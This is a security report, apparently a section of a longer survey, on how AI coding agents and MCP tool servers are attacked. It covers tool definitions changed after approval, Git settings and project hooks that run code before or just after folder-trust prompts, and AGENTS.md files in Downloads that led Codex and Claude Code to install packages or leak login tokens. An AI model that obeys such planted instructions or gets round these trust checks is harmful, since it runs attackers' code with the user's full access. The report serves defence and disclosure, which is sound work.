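The same researchers also tested what happens when the change is harmful. They replaced some tools with versions that could return wrong values, then gave an agent 16 tasks that used four servers. Without any check on the tools' behaviour, 93 of the 1,476 calls that could be checked returned corrupted values, affecting 15 of the 16 tasks. The benchmark still scored every task as a success. A user who judged the agent by whether it seemed to finish the job would have had no reason to suspect the tools.

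### How often servers change

The most direct figures on changes to tool definitions come from *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents cope with changing servers. It compared the tools in servers' original and latest versions and found that 32.5% had been modified and 22.1% deprecated, so some kind of change is normal. The figures do not distinguish a corrected typo from a new purpose, and the time between the two versions varies by server.

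Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected every published version of all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry, a public directory where developers list their servers, as of August 2026. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had a change to their description, packages or remote address, and 40.6% had at least one change that Kraishan calls silent, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed.

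The registry does not record tool definitions, so the descriptions here are short summaries of whole servers. Any rewording of a summary, even a correction, counts as a silent change. The percentages also leave out most servers, because they had published only one version. The 4,547 servers that had changed make up 21% of the whole registry.

Bharti (2026) reached a similar result by a different method in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, comparing 120 snapshots of the same registry taken over 89 days from the end of April 2026. Of the servers present at the start of a 30-day period, 11.9% changed something in their entry before it ended. About 19% did so within 89 days, but Bharti treats this figure as a rough trend because few starting dates allowed such a long follow-up. Only 3.3% of servers changed their summary within 30 days.

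Change was also uneven. Among servers that Bharti could follow through at least ten intervals, three quarters never changed, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. If tool definitions follow the same pattern, a client that asked for approval again after every change would rarely interrupt most users, but would often interrupt those who rely on the servers that change most. Nobody has shown that definitions follow this pattern, and the *MCPEvol-Bench* figures suggest that they change more often than summaries.

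Kraishan overstates how quickly a review at install time goes out of date. He argues that this typically happens the same day, because the median time to a server's first change was zero days. But that median covers only servers that changed, and it counts from when a server was first published, not from when a user installed it. Developers often fix mistakes within hours of a first release, and someone who installs the server three months later gets the corrected version.

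The most concerning change in Kraishan's data is a new remote address, because a different host may mean a different operator. The address changed for 370 servers, or 4.2% of those with several versions. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine and does not claim that any was malicious, but the registry contains nothing that distinguishes a routine move from a takeover. A client that stored the old address at installation would presumably keep using it until it looked the server up again. Such moves are rare over shorter periods. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026), which tested remote servers in October and November, found that by the second round 984 registry entries still listed the same address, six listed a different one and one no longer listed a usable address.

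### How clients react, and whether anyone has been harmed

There is less evidence on what clients do when an approved definition changes. According to *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for safer tool definitions, clients often record approval by the tool's name and do not recheck the complete definition before each call, so a change does not trigger a new prompt. *MCP-38* stated in March 2026 that current clients do not alert users to changed definitions. Both are general descriptions without results for individual products, some of which may do better.

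*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tested four kinds of attack on seven client products, using tool definitions that were malicious from the start. Reactions varied widely. When a definition contained hidden instructions to read sensitive files, Anthropic's Claude Desktop refused, Claude Code partly resisted, and Cursor read the files and passed on their contents without a warning. The results show how much protection remains once a harmful definition reaches the model, as it does after a successful rug pull. They do not show whether any client would have noticed a definition changing, and both the products and their models have changed since the tests.

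There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a remote server's operator changing an approved tool to harm its users. The confirmed rug pull, postmark-mcp, arrived as a package update. Invariant's account was a warning supported by experiments, and none of the registry studies identified a malicious change.

Kraishan also searched servers' published source code for tool descriptions with hidden instructions and found none among 14,353 servers. This is somewhat reassuring about crude attacks, but the search covered only the definitions it could extract, which came from 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. It would also have missed disguised instructions, and published code may differ from what a remote server is running.

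A rug pull on a remote server would be hard to prove afterwards, because the registry has no record of past definitions and most victims would have no copy of the one they approved. Some records may exist elsewhere. Ten days after its warning, Invariant released a scanner that stores hashes of tool definitions and flags changes. The announcement, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), said the company was collecting data on how descriptions change over time.

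## Project code that runs before the folder-trust prompt is answered

In the cases so far, an agent relied on someone's approval for too long or too loosely. A coding agent can also run a project's code before the user answers the folder-trust prompt, and answering no does not undo what the code has already done.

Since 2025, researchers have reported this ordering error in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and several other agents. It has come back several times in Claude Code, although it should be easy to fix because the developers only have to put two steps in the right order.

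### What an agent does before it asks

An agent needs to know something about its surroundings before it can help, and many agents collect this information as soon as they start:

- They read settings. Some belong to the user and others come with the project. In Claude Code, a project's settings take precedence over the user's general ones, according to Nizry.
- They look up versions, by asking other programs on the machine which version they are.
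- They gather Git context, such as the current branch and the files that have changed. paddo (2026), in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, a developer's analysis, explains that this information goes into the instructions the model receives at the start.

Each of these steps can start a program, even though they all look like harmless reading. A settings file may contain commands for the agent to run. Checking a program's version means running the program, which may first load its own configuration from the project folder. Git reads a settings file stored with the project, and several of its settings can name a program for Git to run.

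One of those project settings names a helper program that Git can use to find changed files, because Git can take a long time to find them itself in a large project. Git starts the helper during many routine operations, including the status check that agents make at start-up.

Agents usually also protect against harmful commands by asking the user before running a command and by running it in a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach). But these defences cover only commands that the model chooses. At start-up, before the model is involved, the agent's own code calls Git, and Git starts the helper with all of the user's access. A more careful model would therefore make no difference.

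### Repeated fixes in Claude Code

Anthropic announced an early flaw of this type in Claude Code on 3 October 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), which reproduces the advisory, attributes it to a bug in the trust dialog that let a project's code run before the user accepted. Starting Claude Code in a malicious folder was enough to trigger it. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111.

The next advisory, on 19 November 2025, concerned how Claude Code checked the version of Yarn, a program that installs JavaScript packages. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), Yarn first loaded the project's configuration, which could make it run plugins or a different copy of Yarn. Anthropic had fixed this flaw in version 1.0.39, before it fixed the one it announced in October.

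Nizry, of the code-security company Sonar, found two more ways to bypass the dialog. One used the Git helper described above. Anthropic's first fix, in version 2.0.34 of 5 November 2025, stopped the status check from running before the dialog. But version 2.0.50 still made five other Git requests before it, including one for the user's email address and one for the history of changed files.

Nizry then tried other Git settings that name programs. One had no effect because Git uses it only when writing to a terminal, and others needed an option that Claude Code had not turned on. Another setting worked. The failed attempts were stopped by how Git handled the particular requests Claude Code made, not by anything in Claude Code's design. A small change to a request might have made one of them work.

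Nizry also found that Claude Code's own project settings could make it run code before the dialog appeared, either through a script for fetching the user's API key (the secret that identifies a paying account) or through hooks. Anthropic had fixed both flaws by 16 December 2025, in version 2.0.71. According to paddo, Sonar published the details on 30 April 2026, so users had more than four months to update before then.

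*git clone && Enjoy Your New Backdoor* (2026), a blog post about research by Check Point, describes a related flaw that did not involve running project code. A project's settings could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests, and Claude Code sent requests containing the user's API key to that address before showing the trust dialog. The post dates the fix, version 2.0.65, to January 2026, but that version probably came out before 2.0.71, judging by its number, so January may be when the flaw became public. Delaying only the project's commands until the user answered the prompt would not have prevented this flaw, because Claude Code would still have sent the requests.

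On 19 March 2026, Anthropic announced a flaw in Claude Code that could stop the folder-trust dialog from appearing. Claude Code's permission modes determine how much it may do without asking. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), Claude Code read the mode from its settings files, including the project's, before deciding whether to show the dialog. A project could select a mode that skips permission checks, and Claude Code would then skip the dialog too.

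Claude Code did not show the trust dialog in this case, so delaying the project's commands until after the dialog would not have helped. The user had little reason to notice, since Claude Code also shows no dialog in folders the user has already trusted. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.53.

### GitSpawn

On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security published eight findings in seven command-line agents under the name GitSpawn. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that in each case a project's Git settings named a command that ran with the user's access, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. Manifold wrote that the vulnerability "is not in the model, or in anything new".

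Claude Code 2.1.193, released on 25 June 2026, again ran its start-up status check before the user had answered the trust dialog. Anthropic had moved the check to after the dialog in November 2025. Manifold reported the regression on 26 June, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.196.

GitSpawn worked only if the victim received the project as copied files, including the hidden folder where Git keeps the project's settings. The files could arrive in a zip archive, on a shared drive or USB stick, or through a file-syncing service. Cloning, the ordinary way to copy a project with Git, did not carry the attack because it creates a new settings file instead of copying the original.

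This rules out the easiest way to reach many victims, but people do receive projects as files. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) gives the examples of a client who sends code for review, a contractor who hands over finished work and a job applicant who submits a coding exercise. The recipient may well open the project in an agent to find out what the code does. The condition also does not apply to some flaws in the Claude Code series, because those attacks relied on project settings, which are in an ordinary project file that a clone could deliver.

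Reports differ on which agents were still vulnerable when Manifold published. Blake (2026), in *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*, listed Codex among them, but OpenAI's vulnerability record, published on 1 September and reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), gives fixed versions for both the command-line agent and the desktop app. The command-line fix was in version 0.131.0, which was already out on 3 August, when Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) described another feature of that version. Codex was therefore fixed before the disclosure, at least for users who had updated. That leaves four open findings, the number The Hacker News gives, rather than the five on Blake's list.

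The table shows the last reported status of each finding.

| Agent | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Fixed in 0.131.0 (command line) and in desktop builds numbered 26.519 | OpenAI's vulnerability record |
| goose | Fixed in 1.44.0 | The project's own advisory |
| Cursor | Fixed, version not given | Manifold's report |
| Claude Code, start-up check | Fixed by 2.1.196 | Manifold's report |
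| Claude Code, another path | Open in 2.1.252 on 1 September | Manifold's retest |
| Hermes Agent | Open in 0.21.0 on 1 September | Manifold's retest |
| Qwen Code | Open in 0.22.3 on 1 September | Manifold's retest |
| Grok Build | Open in 1.0.13 on 1 September | Manifold's retest |

Two later checks of Claude Code are encouraging but don't settle whether its remaining path is still open. paddo tested version 2.1.259 with a harmless program and found the start-up path closed, at least in headless mode. In *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*, grith, a company that sells a security tool for agents, reports finding overrides for several risky Git settings in the program files of version 2.1.263. The overrides suggest that Claude Code now neutralises those settings when it calls Git, but their presence in the files doesn't establish grith's claim that Claude Code applies them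 on every call.

paddo read Anthropic's release notes for 2.0.34, 2.1.196 and every later version up to early September, and found no mention of Git or the trust dialog. Anthropic's notes also did not mention its Plugin4Shell fix, so a missing entry does not show that a flaw is still open or that it never existed.

OpenAI published two more records on the same day, both for the Codex desktop app. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) describes how the app inspected a project's Git data as soon as a user opened the folder, without a trust prompt, and could run a program through a different group of settings. In OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026), the app trusted the project's setting for where to find Git hooks, which are commands that Git runs at set points. OpenAI fixed both flaws in the 26.519 builds. A researcher had also found the hook flaw through the hacking contest Pwn2Own, and Zero Day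 Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) lists 2 June as the date of the report to OpenAI.

The severity scores for these flaws are a poor guide to their differences. The Codex helper flaw has a score of 7.3 out of 10, and the flaw in the desktop app's Git inspection has 9.8. Much of the gap comes from scoring the second flaw as if it required no action by the victim, although according to its own record the user has to open the attacker's folder. The Yarn flaw in Claude Code also received 9.8 on that assumption. An administrator who installs updates in order of severity would treat two very similar flaws quite differently.

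There is no sign that attackers used GitSpawn before it was published. Heaton wrote on 9 September that no source had reported exploitation, and that none of the flaws was in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

### How VS Code and JetBrains fixed it

Makers of code editors had faced the same problem in 2021. Researchers at Sonar found that opening a folder in Visual Studio Code or JetBrains editors could run a program named in the project's Git settings. Security researcher Justin Steven found this independently.

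Visual Studio Code's built-in Git extension declared that it could run in untrusted folders, and it called Git several times before the Workspace Trust prompt appeared. According to Sonar, the developers wanted to show people useful information as soon as the editor opened.

Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2021-43891, in version 1.63.1 in December 2021 by making the extension run only in trusted folders. JetBrains added a trust feature in version 2021.3.1 of its editors and required trust before they run Git. (Sonar lists the JetBrains flaw as CVE-2022-24346, while Steven, in *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor*, lists it as CVE-2022-24345.) GitHub accepted the risk in its editor Atom, which had no trust prompt.

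The developers of fish, a command-line shell that can display a project's Git status, kept calling Git automatically but overrode the helper setting each time, according to Steven. This suits a shell, where people move between folders constantly and would not want to answer a trust prompt in each one. However, it protects only against settings the developers know about, whereas Microsoft's fix protects against any Git setting in an untrusted folder that can run a program, including ones nobody has thought to abuse.

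Sonar warned in 2022 that it would be very hard to list the safe settings, and recommended turning off any Git feature that runs without the user's consent. Steven quotes a similar warning from Git's mailing list in 2017 that a great many options can run commands, that anyone labelling them one by one would probably miss some, and that blocking them by default would disrupt many people's work.

Some vendors told Steven that Git should fix the problem. He thought the programs calling Git on untrusted folders were at fault, and Git's security team seemed to agree and had no plans to change how Git treats dangerous settings in a project. In October 2022, Git added an optional protection against a different way of delivering such settings, but grith found that it does not stop the attack in GitSpawn. Agent developers therefore have to protect their users themselves.

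### Cursor's "informative" report

In July 2026, Manifold reported a flaw in Cursor's command-line agent that could be exploited through an ordinary clone. The agent can work in a separate copy of a project, called a worktree, to keep its edits away from the user's files. A new worktree lacks the files that build tools generate, so the agent ran a setup step by default. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, this step ran a command from a project file before the agent asked whether the user trusted the folder.

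Manifold reported the flaw on 20 July. On 23 July, Cursor released a build that runs the setup command only after the prompt is answered. On 29 July, it closed the report as "informative", meaning that it saw no security impact. Cursor published no advisory, and its July changelog does not include the build. Manifold published its findings on 10 August and said that a separate weakness in the agent's sandbox remained.

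Cursor gave two reasons for closing the report. An attacker would need the user to clone or open a hostile project, and Manifold had not demonstrated a way to bypass workspace trust. Manifold replied that the product is meant for cloning projects. It also pointed to CVE-2025-64109, a flaw from the previous year that let a project file start an attacker's server when the user opened the project. Cursor had treated that flaw as a vulnerability, with a severity score of 8.8, even though it had the same precondition.

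Cursor explained its general position that month in response to a different report. The security company Mindgard had found that Cursor on Windows could run a project file disguised as Git. Mindgard reported the flaw to Cursor in December 2025 and published it in July 2026, before a fix was available (The Hacker News, 2026). Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* describes a shared responsibility model in which customers decide which projects to open. Flaws that depend on a malicious project generally fall outside Cursor's bug bounty programme. Customers who work with risky projects can use Workspace Trust, which restricts untrusted folders "when enabled".

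A trust prompt exists for people who have opened a folder and have not yet decided whether to trust it. If opening the folder already makes them responsible for what its code does, their answer to the prompt hardly matters. A company can't pay researchers for every harmful program that a user might choose to run, but that is a poor reason to exclude anything that happens before the prompt.

Cursor's argument about bypassing workspace trust depends on what counts as a bypass. Manifold had not shown that a project could defeat the restrictions after a user said no, but it didn't need to, because the command had run before the user could answer. Cursor's fix moved the command after the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with the view that running it earlier had no security impact. Whether a report earns a bounty is also separate from whether users need to know about it, so Cursor could have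 declined to pay Manifold and still published an advisory for people running older builds.

Cursor later also fixed the Mindgard flaw. Since version 3.13.25, in August 2026, the editor has looked up Git's full path itself and rejected any copy in the open folder.

Other companies have also disagreed about what counts as a vulnerability. In June 2026, the security company Cymulate published related findings about Copilot's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, the Codex desktop app and Cursor's command-line agent. The Hacker News reports that GitHub paid a bounty and then lowered the severity, Google accepted the finding as valid, OpenAI closed it as not applicable, and Cursor closed it as informative. None of the four companies had released a fix by 4 June.

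### Why fixing one path left others open

An attack of this kind needs an action that the agent takes early and something in the project that can make that action run a program. Developers have usually removed one or the other, but an attacker needs only one combination that still works. Anthropic's fix in version 2.0.34 removed one early Git request and left five. OpenAI needed three vulnerability records for Codex because three groups of Git settings could each run a program.

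The number of combinations also grows as developers add features. Cursor released its worktree feature five months after fixing CVE-2025-64109, and the feature again let a project file supply a command. In goose, the vulnerable code was in a command for reviewing changes. According to the goose advisory, as quoted by The Hacker News, a malicious project could run code before goose contacted the model. The review command overrode one Git setting, which affects how file names appear, so the programmer had thought about Git's settings, but apparently for display rather than security.

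A correct fix can be undone later, as the return of Claude Code's status check shows. Someone reorganising the code can easily change the order of two start-up steps by accident, and the program still works normally afterwards. A vendor could catch this by running an automated test before every release, similar to paddo's check, which used a new, untrusted folder and a harmless program that left a mark if it ran. The test would have to cover each feature that starts before the prompt, or it would miss the same paths that the fix missed.

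paddo and grith disagree about the best repair. paddo criticises Anthropic for removing dangerous settings at each place where Claude Code calls Git, because each new feature adds another place. grith considers the overrides correct and praises Anthropic for them. Much depends on how the code is organised. If every Git call goes through one shared function that applies the overrides, a new feature gets them automatically. If programmers have to add them to each call, somebody will eventually forget. Either way, paddo is right that Microsoft's approach is safer for a folder the user has not yet trusted, since it does not require a complete list of dangerous settings.

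Vendors' handling of reports may have slowed fixes too. According to paddo, vendors closed five of Manifold's eight reports as duplicates, so other people had already found the same flaws, and attackers presumably could have as well. When a vendor marks a report as informative or fixes the flaw without an advisory, developers of other agents lose a chance to learn from it and check their own start-up code.

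### What waiting for an answer would cost

Before showing the trust prompt, an agent needs only the folder's location, any record that the user has already trusted it, the user's own settings, and any company-wide policy. It can get all of this without reading the project's settings or calling Git, and it could postpone all other work until the user answers.

Waiting for the answer would be a small inconvenience for users who intend to say yes. They would see the branch name and list of changed files after answering instead of before, and a worktree would take slightly longer to prepare. If the agent saves the answer, this delay would occur only the first time the user opens each folder.

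An agent that does nothing useful until the user trusts the folder is more inconvenient for someone who wants to look at a project before trusting it. It also gives people a reason to say yes, and those who handle many unfamiliar projects may stop considering the question. Sonar praised Workspace Trust but warned that it could lead to decision fatigue.

A limited mode would reduce this pressure by letting the model read the project's files as text without running anything from the folder. Sonar notes that other implementations of Git, such as JGit, do not always support the features that run helper programs, so the agent might use one of them to show some Git information. The developers would have to check which features their chosen implementation supports and maintain a second way of reading Git data.

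Headless mode needs a different solution because there is no prompt to wait for. An agent running in an automated build could refuse any folder that an administrator has not approved in advance, but this would break existing builds that rely on the check being absent. Otherwise, the agent has to override the dangerous settings, and its list of those settings may be incomplete. Agents that run in both modes therefore probably need to show the prompt before any project-controlled work starts and override the dangerous settings in headless mode.

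Delaying work until the user answers the trust prompt also makes answering yes more consequential, since everything that was waiting can then run at once. Datadog Security Labs advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script.

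## What a yes to the folder-trust prompt covers, and for how long

Users who answer yes to a folder-trust prompt usually want to ask the agent about the code or have it fix a bug. The agent may treat the same answer as permission to start programs that the project specifies, before the user has given it any instructions. It then typically saves the answer and applies it to whatever the folder contains months later. Vendors mostly defend both behaviours as intended, so the disputes are about what a yes covers and whether users can tell.

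### TrustFall: servers that start on a yes

On 7 May 2026, the security company Adversa AI published *TrustFall*, Utevsky's study of four command-line agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. Utevsky found that in all four, a project could define its own MCP servers, which the agent started as soon as the user accepted the folder-trust prompt.

An MCP server that runs on the user's machine is an ordinary program with the user's full access, including to files outside the project. It starts without any decision by the model. Claude Code has a separate approval step for a project's servers, but Utevsky found that the project's own settings could supply that approval, in which case the user saw only the folder prompt.

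The four prompts differed in how much a user could learn from them.

| Agent | Warning about the project's servers | List of the servers | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Claude Code's prompt became less informative in version 2.1. Before then, it warned that a project's servers could run code, and it offered three choices: trust everything, trust the folder with its servers turned off, or refuse. The newer prompt reads "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and has no option to leave the servers off.

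Google's *Trusted Folders* says that Gemini CLI's prompt now lists the project's commands, hooks and skills as well as its servers. The prompt also lists any project settings that override the user's own, and flags dangerous ones such as turning off the sandbox. However, the same page says the feature is off by default, so a user who has never turned it on would not see the prompt. Google told AIR in August that it is retiring the product.

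Anthropic has since further restricted what a project can do before the user answers the prompt. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ignores server approvals in a project's shared settings until the user trusts the folder. Since version 2.1.207, it also does not apply approvals in the project's local settings file if the user has never trusted the folder. Neither rule restricts the project once the user says yes, and the documentation implies that the project's approvals then take effect, so the behaviour Utevsky described appears to remain. Utevsky's descriptions of the Cursor and Copilot prompts date from May, and both prompts may have changed.

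### What the user agreed to

Anthropic declined Adversa's report. According to Utevsky, the company regards the trust prompt as the security boundary for everything in a project's configuration, and a yes as consent to all of it. On this view, code crosses the boundary only if it runs before the user answers, which is why Anthropic had fixed flaws of that kind.

Adversa accepted the boundary but argued that users could not tell from the prompt what they were agreeing to. A person may well read "trust this folder" as a judgement about the code in it rather than as permission to run programs that can read their passwords and other projects. Utevsky tested the other three agents only after Anthropic's reply and concluded that the behaviour was an industry-wide convention. Adversa saw no point in reporting it to one vendor at a time, so *TrustFall* includes a reply only from Anthropic.

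A yes does not appear to cover the whole configuration. According to Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*, Claude Code ignores a few settings in project files whatever the user has answered. One is the permission mode that skips checks. When Utevsky wrote, a project could still request that mode, but Claude Code then showed a second warning in red, with refusal preselected. Since version 2.1.257, it has ignored the request. Anthropic evidently considers some settings too powerful for a project to turn on through the folder prompt.

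Utevsky argued that starting a project's servers is one of those powers. The permission mode affects only what the model may do, while a server runs whatever the project's author wrote, without waiting for the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that the red warning was an extra layer of defence for the permission mode and didn't imply that the server setting lacked a boundary. That reply explains why the permission mode has a safeguard, but not why the server setting, which acts sooner and without the model, has none.

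Adversa's case has weak points too. Claude Code's prompt also states that the agent will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here", so users get some notice that code may run. The word "here" is misleading, though, because a server can reach any file that the user can. Anthropic recommends that teams share a settings file so that everyone who copies the project gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins. A team could reasonably want the same for its servers, contrary to Utevsky's claim that nobody has a legitimate reason to put the settings in question into a shared project. Under Adversa's proposal, each member would instead have to opt in once through their own settings, which is a small inconvenience.

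While the two companies disagree, an organisation's administrator can centrally forbid projects from approving their own servers, as Utevsky points out. According to Anthropic, these managed settings override anything in a project's files.

### Why reviewing the hooks is not enough

Gemini CLI's prompt shows that an agent can list what a project is about to start. Such a list is more useful if it is complete, and in August 2026 Datadog Security Labs gave reasons to doubt that it would be. Codex has users review a project's hooks separately from trusting the folder. Datadog's researchers asked whether a malicious project could get the same result as a hook without declaring one.

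Datadog Security Labs tested Codex 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185 and found a way for a project to run code in each. In Codex, the project could use an MCP server, as in TrustFall. In Claude Code, it could use environment settings, which influence the programs that the agent starts. Both methods worked after the user had trusted the folder and before the first request to the model, without a prompt to approve a command.

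Datadog lists other things in a project that can influence what runs: skills, editor tasks, development container settings, files that programming languages load at start-up, and ordinary programs. Any list of dangerous environment settings will be incomplete, because each program can interpret a setting in its own way. Datadog sells a product that monitors coding agents, so it has an interest in stressing the limits of manual review, but its two working examples support the point.

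The finding helps both sides of the TrustFall dispute. It supports Anthropic's view that trust in a project is hard to divide up, since someone who turned off the listed servers could still run the project's code by another route. A prompt that listed only servers might reassure people too much. But the finding also strengthens Adversa's complaint about wording, because a yes permits more than the servers. A vendor could cover all of this without compiling a complete list by adding one plain sentence to its prompt: "If you accept, this project may immediately run programs with your full access."

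Better wording would probably not protect everyone. Datadog cites a campaign, described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to copy and trust malicious projects. Visual Studio Code then ran tasks from those projects. A candidate who wants the job has a strong reason to say yes, and the recruiter has already explained away anything odd.

### When nobody is there to answer

Headless runs show no prompt, so nobody gives the consent that Anthropic's argument relies on. Utevsky reports that Anthropic's official add-on for running Claude Code in GitHub's build system automatically enables a project's servers, which then start without anyone's consent. Builds that process changes from strangers are the most exposed. Utevsky advises running Claude Code only on changes that somebody has reviewed, and keeping production passwords and keys off the machines that run it.

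Google's Gemini CLI used to trust folders automatically in headless mode, according to an advisory reproduced by the security company Miggo. Headless mode now requires explicit trust before it processes a project's configuration files, as interactive mode does. The advisory warned that automated builds relying on the old behaviour would stop loading project settings until someone updated the builds. Google says a headless run in an untrusted folder now stops with an error if the folder-trust feature is on.

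An administrator who needs the build to work can have Gemini CLI skip the folder-trust check for a session. If the build script includes that instruction, every run skips the check, no matter who wrote the change being built. In practice, the administrator has approved code that doesn't exist yet, with no end date. This is still better than silently trusting every folder, because somebody had to decide to skip the check and anyone can find that decision in the script.

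### What the agent remembers

When a person answers the prompt, the agent usually saves the folder's path. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps trust decisions in a file in the user's home directory. Gemini CLI also has a central file there. Keeping the record outside the project is sensible because the project's own files could otherwise mark it as trusted. But the saved path still matches after the files in the folder change, as with the Monday folder.

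A saved yes can also cover folders that do not exist yet. Gemini CLI, like IBM's Bob, lets the user trust a parent folder and everything inside it. Google suggests this option for people who keep all their safe projects in one place. If they later copy an unfamiliar project there, they will not see a prompt for it.

Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* covers the more common case, where the folder stays the same and its contents change. In February 2026, Mindgard reported to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that their coding agents loaded changed project settings without asking again once the user had trusted the folder. Anthropic closed the report as informative, OpenAI as informational, and Google as intended behaviour that it would not fix.

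The companies gave different reasons. Google said it ties trust to the folder's path by design. Anthropic said that trusting a folder means trusting the project's contents as they change, and that users should rely on code review to keep bad changes out. OpenAI worried that people would tire of repeated prompts, especially if several tools each prompted them about the same change.

Mindgard objected that a project's contributors change, as well as its files. A yes given in January also covers a contractor who joins in July, and anyone who steals a colleague's login in between. Reviewers can easily miss a one-word edit to a settings file in a large batch of changes. OpenAI worried about extra prompts, but Mindgard expects very few, because teams rarely touch these settings once a project is running. That seems plausible if prompts cover only the settings that can start programs, though Mindgard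 offers no figures.

Anthropic's answer has a larger gap. Code review covers changes that arrive as commits, but files in a trusted folder can also change without a reviewer seeing them. A dependency can write files there. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious software library added an instruction file to a project and Codex followed it. A browser can also save files there if it uses the folder for downloads.

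The agent also edits the folder, including its own settings. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves that approval in the project's local settings file. Since version 2.1.211, this file has usually been at the top of the Git project, and an approval the user gives while working in one subfolder applies to the whole project.

A change may take effect within seconds. According to Anthropic, Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits to the running session, including edits to hooks and permissions. This is convenient for someone adjusting their own settings, but it means a new hook can take effect before the next session. Claude Code can also run a hook whenever it detects a change to a settings file, which an organisation could use to log these changes.

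### Hooks that outlast the package

Attackers have already used dependencies to change trusted projects. Datadog mentions three malicious npm packages (MAL-2026-3648 in a public database of harmful packages) that added start-up hooks for Claude Code to the projects of people who installed them. The hooks ran whenever someone reopened one of those projects.

The developers had presumably trusted these folders long before, and with good reason. The packages wrote the hooks directly into the folder on the developer's machine, so nobody had to get a commit past a reviewer.

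The saved yes helped the attackers stay, but it was not how they got in, because the packages must already have run code there to add the hooks. *I handed Claude Code the keys*, a post on a community blog, describes a similar attack by an npm worm (a harmful package that spreads itself). According to the post, even if a developer removed the package and cleared npm's stored copies, the hooks would still be on disk, ready to run at the next session. The post is a weaker source than Datadog and does not connect the worm to MAL-2026-3648, but it shows why anyone cleaning up after a malicious package should also check the agent's settings in each project where they installed it.

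A second check, such as Codex's prompt for each new hook, would have alerted the developer to a hook that nobody on the team had written. It could have stopped the hook from running again, but it would not have undone whatever the package did on the first day.

### Instructions in the Downloads folder

Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, found a case in which the new file was a text file rather than a program. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes a coding agent on a customer's machine that tried to install a known malicious npm package. The agent was following instructions in a file named AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder, where its session had started. Forever blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran.

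AGENTS.md is a common name for a file of project instructions, such as how to run the tests. Codex and several other agents read it at the start of a session and follow it. Claude Code has done so since September 2026 in folders without an instruction file in its own format, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026).

Nobody could establish how the file reached the customer's machine. Forever built a web page to show one possible route: it saves a file of that name into Downloads without a click. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried the page. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file by default and showed only a notification, while Brave asked for approval first.

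The Downloads folder meets Bishop and Dilger's environmental condition from the start, because strangers can add files to it during ordinary browsing. If a user trusts the folder once and the agent saves the answer, that yes also covers every instruction file that arrives later.

Forever then tested whether agents would follow such a file:

- **Codex.** The researchers ran the attacker's own file in an isolated virtual machine. They let it install the real package once, and otherwise substituted a harmless program that opened a calculator. The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts.
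- **Claude Code.** The researchers wrote a different file, which tried to make the agent send its traffic to a server they controlled. According to David, this leaked the user's login token in about half of the tests.

A second news report, *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026), reports code execution in Claude Code in about half of the tests, and within the same session in about a fifth. The two accounts may refer to different stages of the same attack. The second report does not give the number of attempts, so its rates are best read as rough.

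David also relays Forever's view that Claude Code was harder to fool than Codex. The tests don't establish this, because the two files contained different instructions. One instruction was to install a package, presented as routine setup, and the other was to change where the agent sent its traffic. The tests do show that whether the agent follows such instructions depends on the model, whereas a hook runs every time.

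In the Codex test, the file also made the agent change settings that apply to every folder on the machine. Later sessions in other folders would load the changed settings, even if the user had deleted the file. A mistaken yes in one folder can therefore affect work in folders that the user had good reason to trust.

It is hard to tell how many people are exposed. Forever reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads, and *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* adds that Claude Code alone had started more than 1,300 sessions there. If those customers are companies, one employee running an agent there may be enough for the whole company to count. Forever's own page also states the figure differently: half of the companies it measured had employees who used coding agents at all, in Downloads or elsewhere. Only one real case is public, and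 the harmful package never ran in it.

Forever concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since their agents are meant to follow instruction files. Both companies advise people to start agents in a project's own folder, and neither commented on the research. But vendors decide how long a yes lasts. Claude Code already makes an exception for the home directory, where a yes lasts only until the session ends, and Anthropic could do the same for Downloads.

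A user who saw the prompt again would still need to notice the new file. Even Gemini CLI's detailed prompt might not help, because instruction files are not among the categories Google lists.

### Trust borrowed from another folder

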